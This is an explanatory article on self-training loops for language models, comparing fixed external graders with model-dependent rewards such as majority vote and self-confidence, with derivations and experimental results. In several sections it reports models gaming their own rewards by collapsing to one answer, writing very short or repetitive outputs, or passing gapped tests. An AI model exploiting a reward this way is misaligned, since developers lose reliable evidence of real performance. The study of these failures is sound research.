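# Fixed and model-dependent reward targets, and what makes a self-training loop stable

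## What are fixed and model-dependent targets, and what counts as stability?

A self-training loop trains a machine-learning model on its own outputs. The model answers a set of problems, some procedure scores the answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The adjusted model then answers the next set. Developers of language models like these loops because they need few or no human-written solutions. A common argument is that the loops remain stable when the scores come from game rules, test suites or proof checkers, and drift when the scores come from the model's own judgments or from users whom the model affects. To assess that argument, we need to define some terms and decide what "stable" means.

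### One turn of the loop

The loops are a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. With a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a whole written output, and the policy is the model being trained. The policy is written as a probability distribution π(y | x; θ), which gives the probability that a model with weights θ writes output y in reply to prompt x. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training changes.

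OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a training service that the company is now winding down, boils the cycle down to "sample, grade, update". Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran it on mathematics problems, and their settings give an idea of the scale of one turn:

1. The training program draws a small batch of prompts, 16 in their case.
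2. The current policy writes several outputs for each prompt, here 32.
3. A grader gives each output a reward. Anything that does this job counts as a grader: a rule, a program, a learned model, the policy itself, a person.
4. The algorithm compares each reward with the average reward for the same prompt. It then changes θ slightly, so that above-average outputs become more probable and below-average ones less.
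5. The changed policy takes over, and the program draws the next batch.

Suppose the correct answer to one of the problems is 15. Of the 32 outputs, 14 end in 12, 10 end in 15, and 8 give various other answers. A grader that holds the reference answer gives a reward of 1 for 15 and 0 for anything else. The average reward is 10/32, or about 0.31, so each correct output is 0.69 above the average, each wrong one is 0.31 below it, and the update shifts probability towards 15. Nobody shows the policy a worked solution, but it must sometimes produce the right answer, because otherwise all the rewards are equal and the update can't favour any output. OpenAI warns that a model with a success rate of zero cannot improve in this way.

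OpenAI's *Graders* describes several kinds of grader used in practice. A string check returns 1 if the output matches a reference text and 0 if it does not. A short program can compute the score instead, or a separate language model can rate the output. A verifiable reward is one that a rule or program computes from a reference answer, a test suite or a proof checker.

The target is the reward function r(x, y), where x is a prompt and y is an output. Training tries to maximise the average reward, J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], where E is the average over prompts and the outputs the policy writes for them. A fixed target gives the same output to a prompt the same reward throughout training, so rₖ(x, y) = r₀(x, y) for every k, where rₖ is the target at turn k. A model-dependent target changes as the policy changes.

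Majority-vote reward is the clearest example of a model-dependent target. It needs no reference answer. An output gets 1 if its answer matches the most frequent answer among the policy's own current samples, and 0 otherwise. In the batch above, the most frequent answer is 12, so every output ending in 12 now gets 1, which is 0.56 above the average of 0.44. The correct outputs get 0, which is 0.44 below the average, so training on the same 32 outputs pushes the policy towards the wrong answer. If 15 became the most frequent answer in a later version of the policy, an output ending in 15 would get 1, even though the same text got 0 before.

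### The argument for graders outside the model

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They divide rewards that need no human labels into two classes. Intrinsic rewards come from the policy's own confidence or from agreement among its samples. External rewards come from a body of unlabelled text, or from a computation such as running a program or checking a proof. They argue that intrinsic rewards cannot take a model beyond what it already knows, but that external rewards don't have this limit. "A compiler does not become a weaker verifier as the model improves," they write, and a proof checker does not hallucinate. Checking an answer is also often much easier than finding one. A proof that takes a mathematician years to find may take seconds to verify, so the grader can still check outputs far beyond anything the policy could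 produce when training began.

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Soft-SVeRL* how fixed and model-dependent targets affect training differently. When the grader is fixed and separate from the policy, an update changes the outputs but not the grading, so the policy can raise its reward only by producing outputs that the grader already scores highly. When the same weights both write and grade, the measured reward can rise because the answers improve or because the grading becomes more permissive, and the update does not distinguish between the two.

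Over hundreds or thousands of turns, a training loop amplifies whatever it rewards. If the reward function changes with the policy, a mistake in the policy can become a mistake in the reward, which the next turn then reinforces. A reward function that does not depend on the policy cannot acquire the policy's mistakes, however long training lasts. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, builds this contrast into its definitions. It calls improvement against "a fixed, external evaluator" convergent, and loops that also modify their own criteria, with no such anchor, "divergent in principle".

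Their phrase joins "fixed" and "external", and they usually argue as if the two were one property. However, a grader can have either property without the other.

### Where the target comes from, and whether it moves

Reward targets differ in whether they change during training and in whether the grader's verdicts derive from the policy (or an earlier copy of it). These two properties vary independently, so there are four possible kinds of target.

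| | External: verdicts do not derive from the policy | Model-derived: verdicts come from the policy or an earlier copy |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed during training** | The rules of Go; the proof checker Lean | Labels voted once by a frozen base model |
| **Moving during training** | Live users who rate the current model | Majority vote over the current policy's samples |

The rules of Go determine who has won a finished game, and the result is the same whenever they are applied. Lean, a formal language for mathematics, has a similar role: its small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects a complete proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents AlphaProof, a system that learned to prove theorems with Lean as its grader. AlphaProof loses one point for each proof step, and an attempt ends when Lean confirms a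 proof or time runs out, so short valid proofs score best. Google DeepMind modelled the system on AlphaZero, its earlier program for Go, chess and shogi. AlphaProof's success rate on problems outside the training set rose consistently during its main training phase, which was equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. No system in the table's other cells has a record like that of AlphaZero and AlphaProof, and much of the argument's appeal rests on these two.

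For an example of a target that is fixed and yet model-derived, Shafayat and colleagues had a base model vote on the answers to all the training problems before reinforcement learning began. They stored the winning answers as pseudo-labels, that is, answers that training treats as correct although nobody has checked them, and trained the policy against the stored list. The list never changed. Every entry in it nevertheless came from an earlier copy of the policy, mistakes included. (Training proved much steadier than with votes that the policy renewed at each turn, so keeping a target fixed does seem to do some work by itself.)

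Ratings from live users are the reverse case. They are external in origin, but the model may alter the expectations of the people who give them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A moving target is not always model-dependent, however, because tastes also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes research that treats drifting preferences as a "non-stationary" reward, one whose function changes with time, and that gives older preference data exponentially less weight. A company that rewrites its test suite halfway through training also moves the target without any influence from the policy.

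Majority vote over current samples belongs in the last cell, as does every design in which the same weights both answer and grade. Some designs change cells during training. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained an image generator against a frozen copy of its own judge and updated that judge every 2,000 steps. The target stayed fixed within each of the five rounds but changed between rounds. Whether a target counts as fixed therefore depends on the stretch of training considered.

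### Correctness is a separate property

A frozen language model from another developer, used as a grader, belongs in the same cell of the table as Lean, though hardly anyone would trust the two equally. They differ in correctness, meaning whether the grader rewards the outputs that actually accomplish the task, and the table does not cover correctness. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (2026) also distinguishes these problems: verifiers may make mistakes, learned reward models may be biased, and self-verification may depend on the model's current abilities.

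*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes the distinction exact by defining, alongside the verifier's reward, a correctness indicator c(x, y) that equals 1 when the output accomplishes the intended task. Outputs then fall into three groups: correct, rejected, and accepted but wrong. Code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they omit belongs to the third group. Average reward depends only on how often the verifier accepts an output, so correct outputs and accepted errors count equally. A test suite with a gap is still a fixed, external target, and it rewards the same wrong programs throughout training.

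Even Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement it is given. To obtain enough training problems, Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical prose into some 80 million formal statements. They point out that an unfaithful translation still makes a valid exercise, since AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. That is true for practice, but a proof of an unfaithful translation is not a proof of the original theorem.

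A target can be right without being fixed or external. The policy's majority answer is usually correct on easy problems, and a user who presses thumbs-down has often noticed a real fault.

### Four meanings of "stable"

The word "stable" covers several claims in this debate. The weakest is that the objective, the function r, stays the same from turn to turn. This is true of a fixed target by definition, so no experiment could support or undermine it.

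People also call a loop stable when the optimisation settles, meaning that further updates hardly change the policy. A constant objective does not guarantee this. Chen and colleagues cite training runs on programming tasks in which the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, although the reward was verifiable throughout. A loop can also settle when the target moves. A proof by He and colleagues shows that majority-vote training converges on the answer that was most frequent at the start, provided that this answer stays in the majority and every update makes it more probable. The proof applies whether or not the answer is correct, so a loop can settle on a wrong answer.

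Developers mostly care about whether true performance falls. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that it can fall even when the objective stays constant. In the paper's example, a benchmark scores a program on a number of tasks under a time limit, and the loop accepts a new version only when the score goes up. The paper constructs a sequence of accepted versions along which the score rises from 0 to k while the number of tasks solved without a time limit falls from 2k to k. The benchmark is the same at every step, and the construction involves neither an adversary nor a program that refers to itself. Moya and colleagues reach a similar result for reinforcement learning. In an idealised version of training that follows the exact gradient of the average reward, that average can never decrease, but the probability of a correct output can.

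A developer who sees a score of 60% in March and 70% in June wants to know whether the model has improved or the marking has become easier. With a fixed target and the same set of prompts, the two scores measure the same thing. A majority-vote reward of 0.7 means only that 70% of the samples agreed with one another, and the majority answer can change between dates. A self-grading model can even lose its ability to tell good outputs from bad while it trains, as Chen and Pan found by having their image judge rescore the same pairs of pictures at every checkpoint. Unless scores from different dates are comparable, nobody can establish from them alone whether performance has fallen. The prompts matter too, because if they become easier between March and June, the average reward goes up under any target.

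The argument for fixed external graders is strongest as a claim about the objective and, when the prompts stay the same, about comparable scores. People tend to believe it as a claim about true performance. A compiler does not become less reliable as the model improves, but the model's programs could still get worse. To rule that out, we must also assume that the target is correct for the intended task and that the optimisation moves towards it. Chen and colleagues use "convergent" for improvement against a fixed external evaluator, but later remark, with the collapsing programming runs in mind, that even in the most verifiable settings "the loop is not self-stabilizing". These statements are compatible only if they concern different kinds of stability.

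## Why does a reward that does not depend on the model make steady improvement possible?

If the reward stays the same while the weights change, a training program can estimate the gradient of the average reward from the policy's own samples. Under a few assumptions, small steps along this gradient improve the average reward. If the reward also depends on the weights, the gradient has a second term, which self-grading methods usually leave out.

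### Climbing a fixed reward

Take a single prompt, and shorten π(y | x; θ) to π_θ(y). Written out over all possible outputs, the expected reward J is:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y) = E[r(y)]

The gradient ∇J records how fast J changes as each weight changes, so a small enough step along it raises J. If r is fixed, only the probabilities vary, and ∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π_θ(y). Nobody can compute this sum directly, because a language model has far too many possible outputs. However, ∇π_θ(y) equals π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y), which turns the sum into an average over outputs that the policy itself writes:

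∇J(θ) = E[r(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

This is the policy gradient. The factor ∇log π_θ(y), called the score, is the change in the weights that makes output y more probable. The program samples outputs, multiplies each one's score by its reward, and averages the results. It does not need to differentiate the reward, so a compiler or a proof checker can serve as the grader. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, state that the formula requires a reward with no explicit dependence on θ.

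Training programs also subtract the average reward for the prompt, as in the loop described earlier. This reduces noise without changing the expected direction, because probabilities add up to 1, so the scores average to zero, and so does any constant multiple of them.

Popular algorithms also rescale the rewards in other ways, but the argument still holds. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, analysed several of them with rewards of 0 and 1, where J is the probability p of a correct answer. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, maximizes p itself. Rejection sampling, which trains only on the correct samples, maximizes something close to log p. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that divides by the spread of the rewards in each group, maximizes something close to the arcsine of √p. All three functions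 increase with p, so for a single question, maximizing any of them means maximizing p. The algorithms differ in how much weight they give to different questions. Relative to REINFORCE, rejection sampling gives a question with a 1% success rate 50 times as much weight as one with a 50% success rate, and GRPO gives it about 5 times as much.

### How much the gradient guarantees

A few dozen samples give only a noisy estimate of the gradient. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026), a textbook, derives an inequality for a single noisy step. For an unbiased estimate, meaning one that equals the true gradient on average, a simplified version reads:

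expected change in J ≥ α(1 − αL/2)|∇J|² − ½α²Lσ²

Here α is the step size, L measures how abruptly the gradient can change between nearby settings of the weights, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The first term is the gain from moving uphill, and the second is the amount that noise subtracts from it. For small steps, halving α roughly halves the first term but quarters the second. So wherever the gradient is not zero, a small enough step raises J on average. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, J cannot go above 1, so it cannot keep rising at the same rate forever and the gradient must shrink. Training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero.

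The argument needs all of the following:

- The reward for each output and the mix of prompts stay the same.
- The gradient estimate is unbiased. In particular, the samples come from the current policy, or the program corrects for the difference.
- J is smooth, so L is finite.
- The noise has bounded variance.
- J has an upper limit.
- The steps are small enough, and they shrink over time if training is to settle exactly.

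The last condition is usually that the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as with steps proportional to 1/k. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to (Almost) Locally Optimal Policies* (2019) proves convergence to stationary points for shrinking steps. It also shows that training with a constant step size reaches only a neighbourhood of such points, and that a smaller step shrinks the neighbourhood but slows progress. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives similar results for noisy gradient methods in general.

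Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, study how small the update steps must be for success to improve when a program can verify the rewards. They track the log-odds of success, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the success rate. Each update changes the log-odds by the step size times a measure of how well the update points towards correct outputs, plus an error proportional to the square of the step size. When updates point towards correct outputs and the step size is below a certain threshold, the first term outweighs the error and the success rate rises. Above the threshold, the error can outweigh the first term. Suk and Duan construct a case in which every update points in a helpful direction, but the steps are so large that the success rate falls at every step and approaches zero. The reward is fixed and correct throughout, so the collapse comes from the step size rather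 than the grader.

If a coin toss decides each reward, the policy gradient is zero on average because the rewards are unrelated to the outputs, but individual runs can still change the model a lot. Mao and colleagues took a partly trained version of the language model OLMo-2 and trained it further with random rewards, on prompts that combined a standard mathematics instruction with a question made of random tokens. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. The reward contained no information about which answers were correct, so the improvement must have drawn on abilities the model already had. Rising accuracy in one run is therefore weak evidence that the reward taught the model anything.

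A stationary point is also not necessarily the best policy. J is not concave, so its graph can have several peaks, and *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) points out that a stationary point may be a local maximum or a saddle point. Guaranteeing the best policy requires a further condition. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) uses gradient dominance, under which every stationary point is globally optimal. A fixed reward does not by itself ensure that a large language model satisfies this condition.

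### When the reward contains the weights

Now let the reward depend on the policy, and write it r_θ(y). A change in the weights alters both the outputs and their grades, so the product rule gives two terms:

∇J(θ) = E[r_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇r_θ(y)]

The first term shifts probability towards outputs that score well under the current grading. The second changes the grading so that the current outputs score better. Self-grading methods usually follow only the first term and treat each score as a constant, even when the same weights produced it. This avoids training the model to grade leniently, which following the second term would do. But the remaining term is not, in general, the gradient of the expected reward, so the guarantee above no longer applies.

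The size of the problem depends on the reward. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with a fixed check of the answers plus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π_θ/π_ref), where π_θ is the current model and π_ref is the starting model. Because the penalty depends on the current weights, it introduces the second term, which the answer check does not.

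Programs commonly estimate the penalty by either −log u or u − 1 − log u, where u = π_ref/π_θ. Both have the right average. Shah and colleagues put each formula into the reward and left out the second gradient term. With −log u, the missing term is the average score, which is zero, and training was stable. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) works through the same cancellation. With u − 1 − log u, the missing term is not zero, so the gradient was biased, and training collapsed. A biased gradient does not always have this effect. When Shah and colleagues removed the second formula from the reward and differentiated it directly, as popular versions of GRPO do, the gradient was also biased, but training remained stable.

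If the missing term stays small, part of the guarantee still holds. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves this for an algorithm that adjusts its own objective according to the rewards it observes and ignores the effect of that adjustment on the gradient. If the resulting error is bounded and the step sizes shrink, training still reaches a neighbourhood of a stationary point. The error diminishes if the reward statistics stabilize.

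In other cases the remaining update is not the gradient of any function at all. There is a standard test for this. If an update comes from a function, the rate at which the push on weight 1 changes with weight 2 must equal the rate at which the push on weight 2 changes with weight 1. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, applied the test to a different omission. Many reinforcement-learning programs value later rewards less than earlier ones, but leave out one of the discount factors that the correct gradient requires. Nota and Thomas found a two-weight example in which the two rates differ everywhere. In another example, exact updates without any noise drive the policy towards the worst possible behaviour, whether or not later rewards count for less. The rewards in both examples are fixed, so a fixed target does not help if the program fails to follow its gradient.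 (The omission is harmless when an episode consists of a single action, as it does when a language model's whole output counts as one.)

An update that climbs a function cannot keep returning to its starting point, at least with small steps, because the function would have to be higher on each return. Without such a function, the policy can go round in circles. Suppose a model answers A or B to two questions, choosing A with probability p₁ on the first and p₂ on the second, and its grading of each question depends on its habits on the other:

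- On question 1, A earns p₂ and B earns 1 − p₂.
- On question 2, A earns 1 − p₁ and B earns p₁.

If the model begins by favouring A on both questions, training makes A more common on question 1 and less common on question 2. Once B is the more common answer on question 2, A becomes less common on question 1. Once B is more common there too, A becomes more common again on question 2, and the policy soon returns to where it started. The average reward over the two questions is exactly one half for every policy, so the full gradient is zero and training cannot raise the average. The example is artificial, but games between learning players can produce similar cycles.

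When a model has only one weight, its updates can't cycle. Integrating the update over the weight always gives a function that the updates climb. In a small example of majority voting, this function is a surprising one.

### Two answers and a vote of three

Suppose a model is given one question with two answers, one correct and one wrong. Let p be the probability that it gives the correct one, and let its only adjustable weight be the logit z = log(p/(1−p)). At z = 0 the answers are equally likely, and increasing z makes the correct one more likely.

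Suppose first that the grader knows the right answer and gives it a reward of 1. A correct sample turns up with probability p, and its score is 1 − p. A wrong sample earns nothing. The expected push on z is therefore

p(1−p)

which is positive whenever p lies strictly between 0 and 1. It can be very weak, however. Starting from p = 0.001, with a step size of 1, the model needs about a thousand average updates to reach even odds.

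Now replace the answer key with a majority vote over three samples. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, works out this case. A correct sample is in the majority if at least one of the other two is also correct, which has probability 1 − (1−p)². A wrong sample is in the majority with probability 1 − p². At p = 0.4, these come to 0.64 and 0.84, so a wrong answer is the better bet. The difference between the two probabilities is 2p − 1, and the expected push becomes

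p(1−p)(2p−1)

The extra factor is negative below p = 0.5 and positive above it. The table shows how p changes over two average updates with a step size of 1.

| Starting p | Reward | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Correct answer | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | Majority of three | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 0.60 | Correct answer | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | Majority of three | 0.61 | 0.62 |

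From 0.6, both rewards improve the model, though the vote does so more slowly. From 0.4, they pull in opposite directions. Changing the algorithm does not rescue the vote. Ding shows that subtracting the group's average reward multiplies the push by 2/3, and GRPO multiplies it by √2, so only the speed changes. Larger votes alter the exact formula but still favour whichever answer is ahead. (Ding's main subject is what happens when many problems share parameters, which adds a further way to fail.)

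The usual story is that the vote fails because the model keeps moving its own target. The target does move: the expected reward for a correct answer falls from 0.64 to 0.61 over the two updates from p = 0.4. Yet the loop is climbing a function that never changes. The probability that two independent samples agree is

p² + (1−p)²

and its gradient with respect to z is 2p(1−p)(2p−1), exactly twice the majority-vote push. So on average, every update follows the gradient of agreement at half its full length. Starting from either 0.4 or 0.6, agreement rises from 0.52 to 0.53 in two updates. It is lowest at p = 0.5 and reaches its maximum of 1 at both ends, where the model always gives the right answer or always gives the wrong one. Even the missing gradient term is zero in this example. Optimisation works exactly as it should, and takes the model to whichever end it started nearer.

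In *Confidence Is All You Need*, Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) train directly on agreement, the principle behind majority voting. They reward each output with its own probability under a frozen copy of the current policy. With two answers, this produces the same push as the vote of three. Here the missing gradient term equals the one the program keeps, so leaving it out halves the gradient without changing its direction. After only 10 or 20 updates, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a standard set of 500 competition problems rose from 51.4% to 72.6%. Agreement can evidently be a useful objective for a model whose most probable answers are mostly right.

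The objective does not depend on whether the model's answers are right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves, much as He and colleagues did, that the model converges on its favourite answer, right or wrong. He and colleagues also derive the policy that each of several confidence-based rewards favours, and in every case it puts more weight on what the earlier policy already preferred.

### Moving targets and wrong targets

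A moving target and a wrong target are therefore different problems, and the two-answer model separates them easily. If training starts again at p = 0.4 with a pseudo-label stored from one large vote beforehand, that label will almost certainly be the wrong answer. The expected push is then −p(1−p), and after two updates p falls to about 0.30, compared with 0.38 when the vote is renewed each time. Freezing the target makes p fall faster because a renewed vote of three still sometimes picks the right answer.

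The two faults also need different remedies. Smaller steps or a slower-changing grader can help when the target moves too quickly for the policy to settle, but they do not fix a grader that prefers the wrong outputs. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) supports this distinction with a convergence bound for agents trained on the verdicts of a world model, a learned substitute for running their experiments. The bound on the final shortfall has three terms: one shrinks as training continues, one shrinks with the step size, and one comes from the world model's bias and contains neither the number of updates nor the step size. An upper bound does not prove that every biased grader causes a loss, but the stored wrong vote does cause one, and more training makes it worse.

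Other loops besides majority voting can also settle while their targets move. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study systems in which the deployed policy changes its own rewards and surroundings. They prove that, under certain conditions, including limits on how strongly the surroundings respond to the policy, repeated retraining converges to a performatively stable policy, which is one that is optimal for the rewards its own deployment produces. Such a policy can still be bad. In the two-answer model, a policy that always gives the wrong answer is stable because that answer wins every vote and earns the full reward.

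A developer cannot tell from the reward curve whether the loop is making the model better or worse. The expected majority-vote reward is 1 − p(1−p), which is 0.76 at both p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, and in both cases it rises to about 0.77 after two updates, even though the model that starts at 0.6 is getting better and the one that starts at 0.4 is getting worse. To see the difference, the developer needs some answers checked from outside the loop.

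## What happens when the model's own answers set the reward?

Several research groups have trained two copies of one model on the same problems with the same algorithm, changing only the source of the reward. One copy's reward comes from reference answers, and the other's comes from the model's own votes or confidence. The researchers then test both copies on problems with known answers that weren't used in training. Usually the two copies improve together for a while, and then the self-graded one gets much worse.

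### Majority vote against reference answers

Shafayat and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model already specialised in mathematics. They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, a standard collection; 919 questions from the 1983 to 2023 papers of the AIME, an American invitational competition; and DAPO, a challenging set of 17,398 problems, mostly from a website that prepares students for competitions. They tested on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers and the AMC, an easier competition, averaging accuracy over 32 sampled answers to each question.

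On MATH and the old AIME papers, the model trained on its own majority-vote answers matched the peak accuracy of the model trained on reference answers, within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, the two models improved at similar rates at first, but the majority-vote model peaked between 400 and 600 steps and then got worse, while the reference-trained model kept improving slowly. The majority-vote model's best accuracy on DAPO was about 75% of what the reference-trained model eventually reached. On all three training sets, the majority-vote model at its best was about twice as accurate as the model before training.

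As test accuracy collapsed, the majority-vote reward jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the starting model, so the decline did not come from a failure to optimise. By step 1,200, the model answered every prompt with a few incoherent tokens and a boxed 1. For example, one prompt asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, which is 8. Before training, the model began to work it out step by step. Afterwards, it wrote "espionage" and a boxed 1. Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question is an optimal policy for this reward, since all the samples agree.

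The KL penalty does not seem to explain the collapse by itself. Shafayat and colleagues put a small KL penalty into the reward and estimated it with the formula u − 1 − log u, the same combination that made training collapse in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. However, both copies trained with this penalty, and the one with reference answers kept improving. In experiments by He and colleagues, training with majority voting also collapsed without any KL penalty.

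The good result on MATH depends partly on when the comparison stopped, because the self-graded model collapsed there too when Shafayat and colleagues trained it for more than two passes through the data. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model without the mathematical specialisation. Training was again stable on MATH and collapsed on DAPO, and the results on the old AIME papers were mixed.

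A developer can keep the early gains by stopping training in time. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so any one of them could have served as a warning. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with reference answers, was enough to choose a good stopping point. Majority voting with this check needs few labels, but it no longer relies on the model's judgment alone.

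### Five ways for a model to reward itself

He et al. ran a broader set of experiments, mostly with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a much smaller model, on about 17,000 DAPO problems. Majority voting again matched or beat reference answers early on, but then test accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising. They also measured reward accuracy, the share of samples that get the same reward from the vote as from the reference answer. It fell too, so the vote was becoming less accurate on the training problems themselves.

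To find out whether better settings would prevent the collapse, they varied four of them:

- **Sampling temperature**, which controls how random the outputs are. Low temperatures made the vote unstable. A high one kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak accuracy.
- **Mini-batch size**, which determines how many updates the program makes before it collects new outputs. With one output group per update, and therefore many updates on ageing outputs, the model collapsed within 20 steps. Training lasted longest with a single update per batch.
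- **A KL penalty**, which delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.
- **The number of samples in each vote.** With 32 samples the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer it survived a full pass through the data.

A larger vote only picks the answer the model gives most often more consistently, whether or not that answer is right. When He and colleagues combined the settings that had helped, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

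They also compared majority voting with four rewards that measure the model's confidence. All four are computed from the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token (a small unit of text), but they fail in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A final answer that most samples share | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Gradual decline |
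| Token-level entropy | Little uncertainty, on average, about the next token | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
| Probability | A high probability of the whole output | Very short answers |

The answers are short because the reward is the probability of the whole output, which is the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an output of 10 tokens scores about 0.35 and one of 100 tokens scores about 0.00003, so the model can raise its reward by leaving out the working. Li and colleagues improved a model with the same reward, but they stopped after 10 or 20 updates.

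Averaging over the tokens removes the advantage of short answers but rewards repetition. Once a model has written the same phrase several times, it can predict the next repetition with near certainty, so each extra repetition raises the average, whatever the rest of the output contains.

Majority voting has neither loophole, because it depends only on final answers. Self-certainty also declined slowly in these experiments, and the mini-batch size and the number of samples hardly affected it. It did not improve the model much either.

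### Training on one problem at a time

He and colleagues tested whether training corrects a model's mistakes or only makes it more certain of the answers it already gave, which accuracy over a whole data set can't show. They picked 25 MATH problems at random and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each one separately for 100 passes, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always chooses the most probable next token.

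For 22 of the 25 problems, training did not change whether the greedy answer was right, and the model became more confident in that answer. He and colleagues call this sharpening, meaning that training raises the probability of answers the policy already prefers. On the other three problems, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. For the two that became right, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct even while the greedy answer was still wrong, so the reward favoured the correct answer.

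In a second experiment, He and colleagues chose six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and trained the model on one of them at a time. Its greedy answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right, even though the training had been reinforcing mistakes. These two problems were favourable cases, because their answers had also changed from wrong to right in the first experiment. Still, the result shows that training on one problem can change the answer to another.

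### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues' proof that majority voting settles on the initial majority answer considers a single problem. Let pₖ be the probability that the policy at turn k gives the majority answer, and let rₖ be the majority-vote reward. Suppose the next policy is chosen to maximise the average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the current policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best choice is

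π*(y) = πₖ(y) exp(rₖ(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The reward is either 1 or 0, so the formula multiplies the probability of every output with the majority answer by α = e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales the total. The new probability of the majority answer is

p* = αpₖ / (αpₖ + 1 − pₖ)

Each update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by α. With β = 1, an answer that starts at a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then to 0.83, 0.93 and 0.97.

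A real update covers only part of this distance. He and colleagues write it as pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + ηₖ(p* − pₖ), where ηₖ is the fraction covered. Their proof needs two assumptions:

1. The majority answer is the same at every turn.
2. Each update covers at least some minimum fraction η of the distance.

The remaining gap, 1 − pₖ, then shrinks towards zero. Once it is small, each turn multiplies it by at most about 1 − η(1 − 1/α), which is less than 1, so convergence is geometric. If every update covers the whole distance, the factor is e^(−1/β).

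The theorem as first stated in the paper only requires pₖ to rise at every turn, which is not enough. A probability that starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025 and so on never gets past 0.6. The minimum fraction in the proof rules this out.

The result also depends on the KL penalty applying to movement away from the current policy, so that the reference point moves with the model. If the reference point stayed at the starting model, p would stop at 0.64 in the example above. With β = 0.005, the value that He and colleagues tried in training, the formula would put the stopping point so close to 1 that fixing the reference point would make no practical difference.

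To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four separate problems for 50 steps each, with 1,024 samples in every vote. On each problem, the same answer remained the most frequent throughout. It started with between 7% and 15% of the votes and finished with at least 98.5%. The two-answer model in the previous section behaves the same way.

### What the theorem leaves unexplained

If the majority answer to every problem stays the same, so does the number of problems where it is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, but its majority answer is right on 50 problems out of 100. According to the theorem, the model ends up always giving the majority answer, so its accuracy becomes 50% and stays there. Accuracy might rise or fall along the way because some problems converge faster than others.

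The experiments contradict this in both directions. When Shafayat and colleagues' model answers 1 to every prompt, 1 has become the majority answer even to problems for which the model once preferred something else. They also found base models whose reward accuracy fell below 1%, which can happen only if nearly all samples for nearly all problems agree on a wrong answer. If the initial majority was right on even a modest share of the problems, many majorities must have changed from right to wrong.

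Training can also change the majority answer from wrong to right. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by majority vote on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME. Before training, the majority answer among 1,024 samples was right on about 51% of the questions. If the majority answers had stayed the same, the trained model's average accuracy could not have exceeded that. It reached 68%, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on a net total of about five questions.

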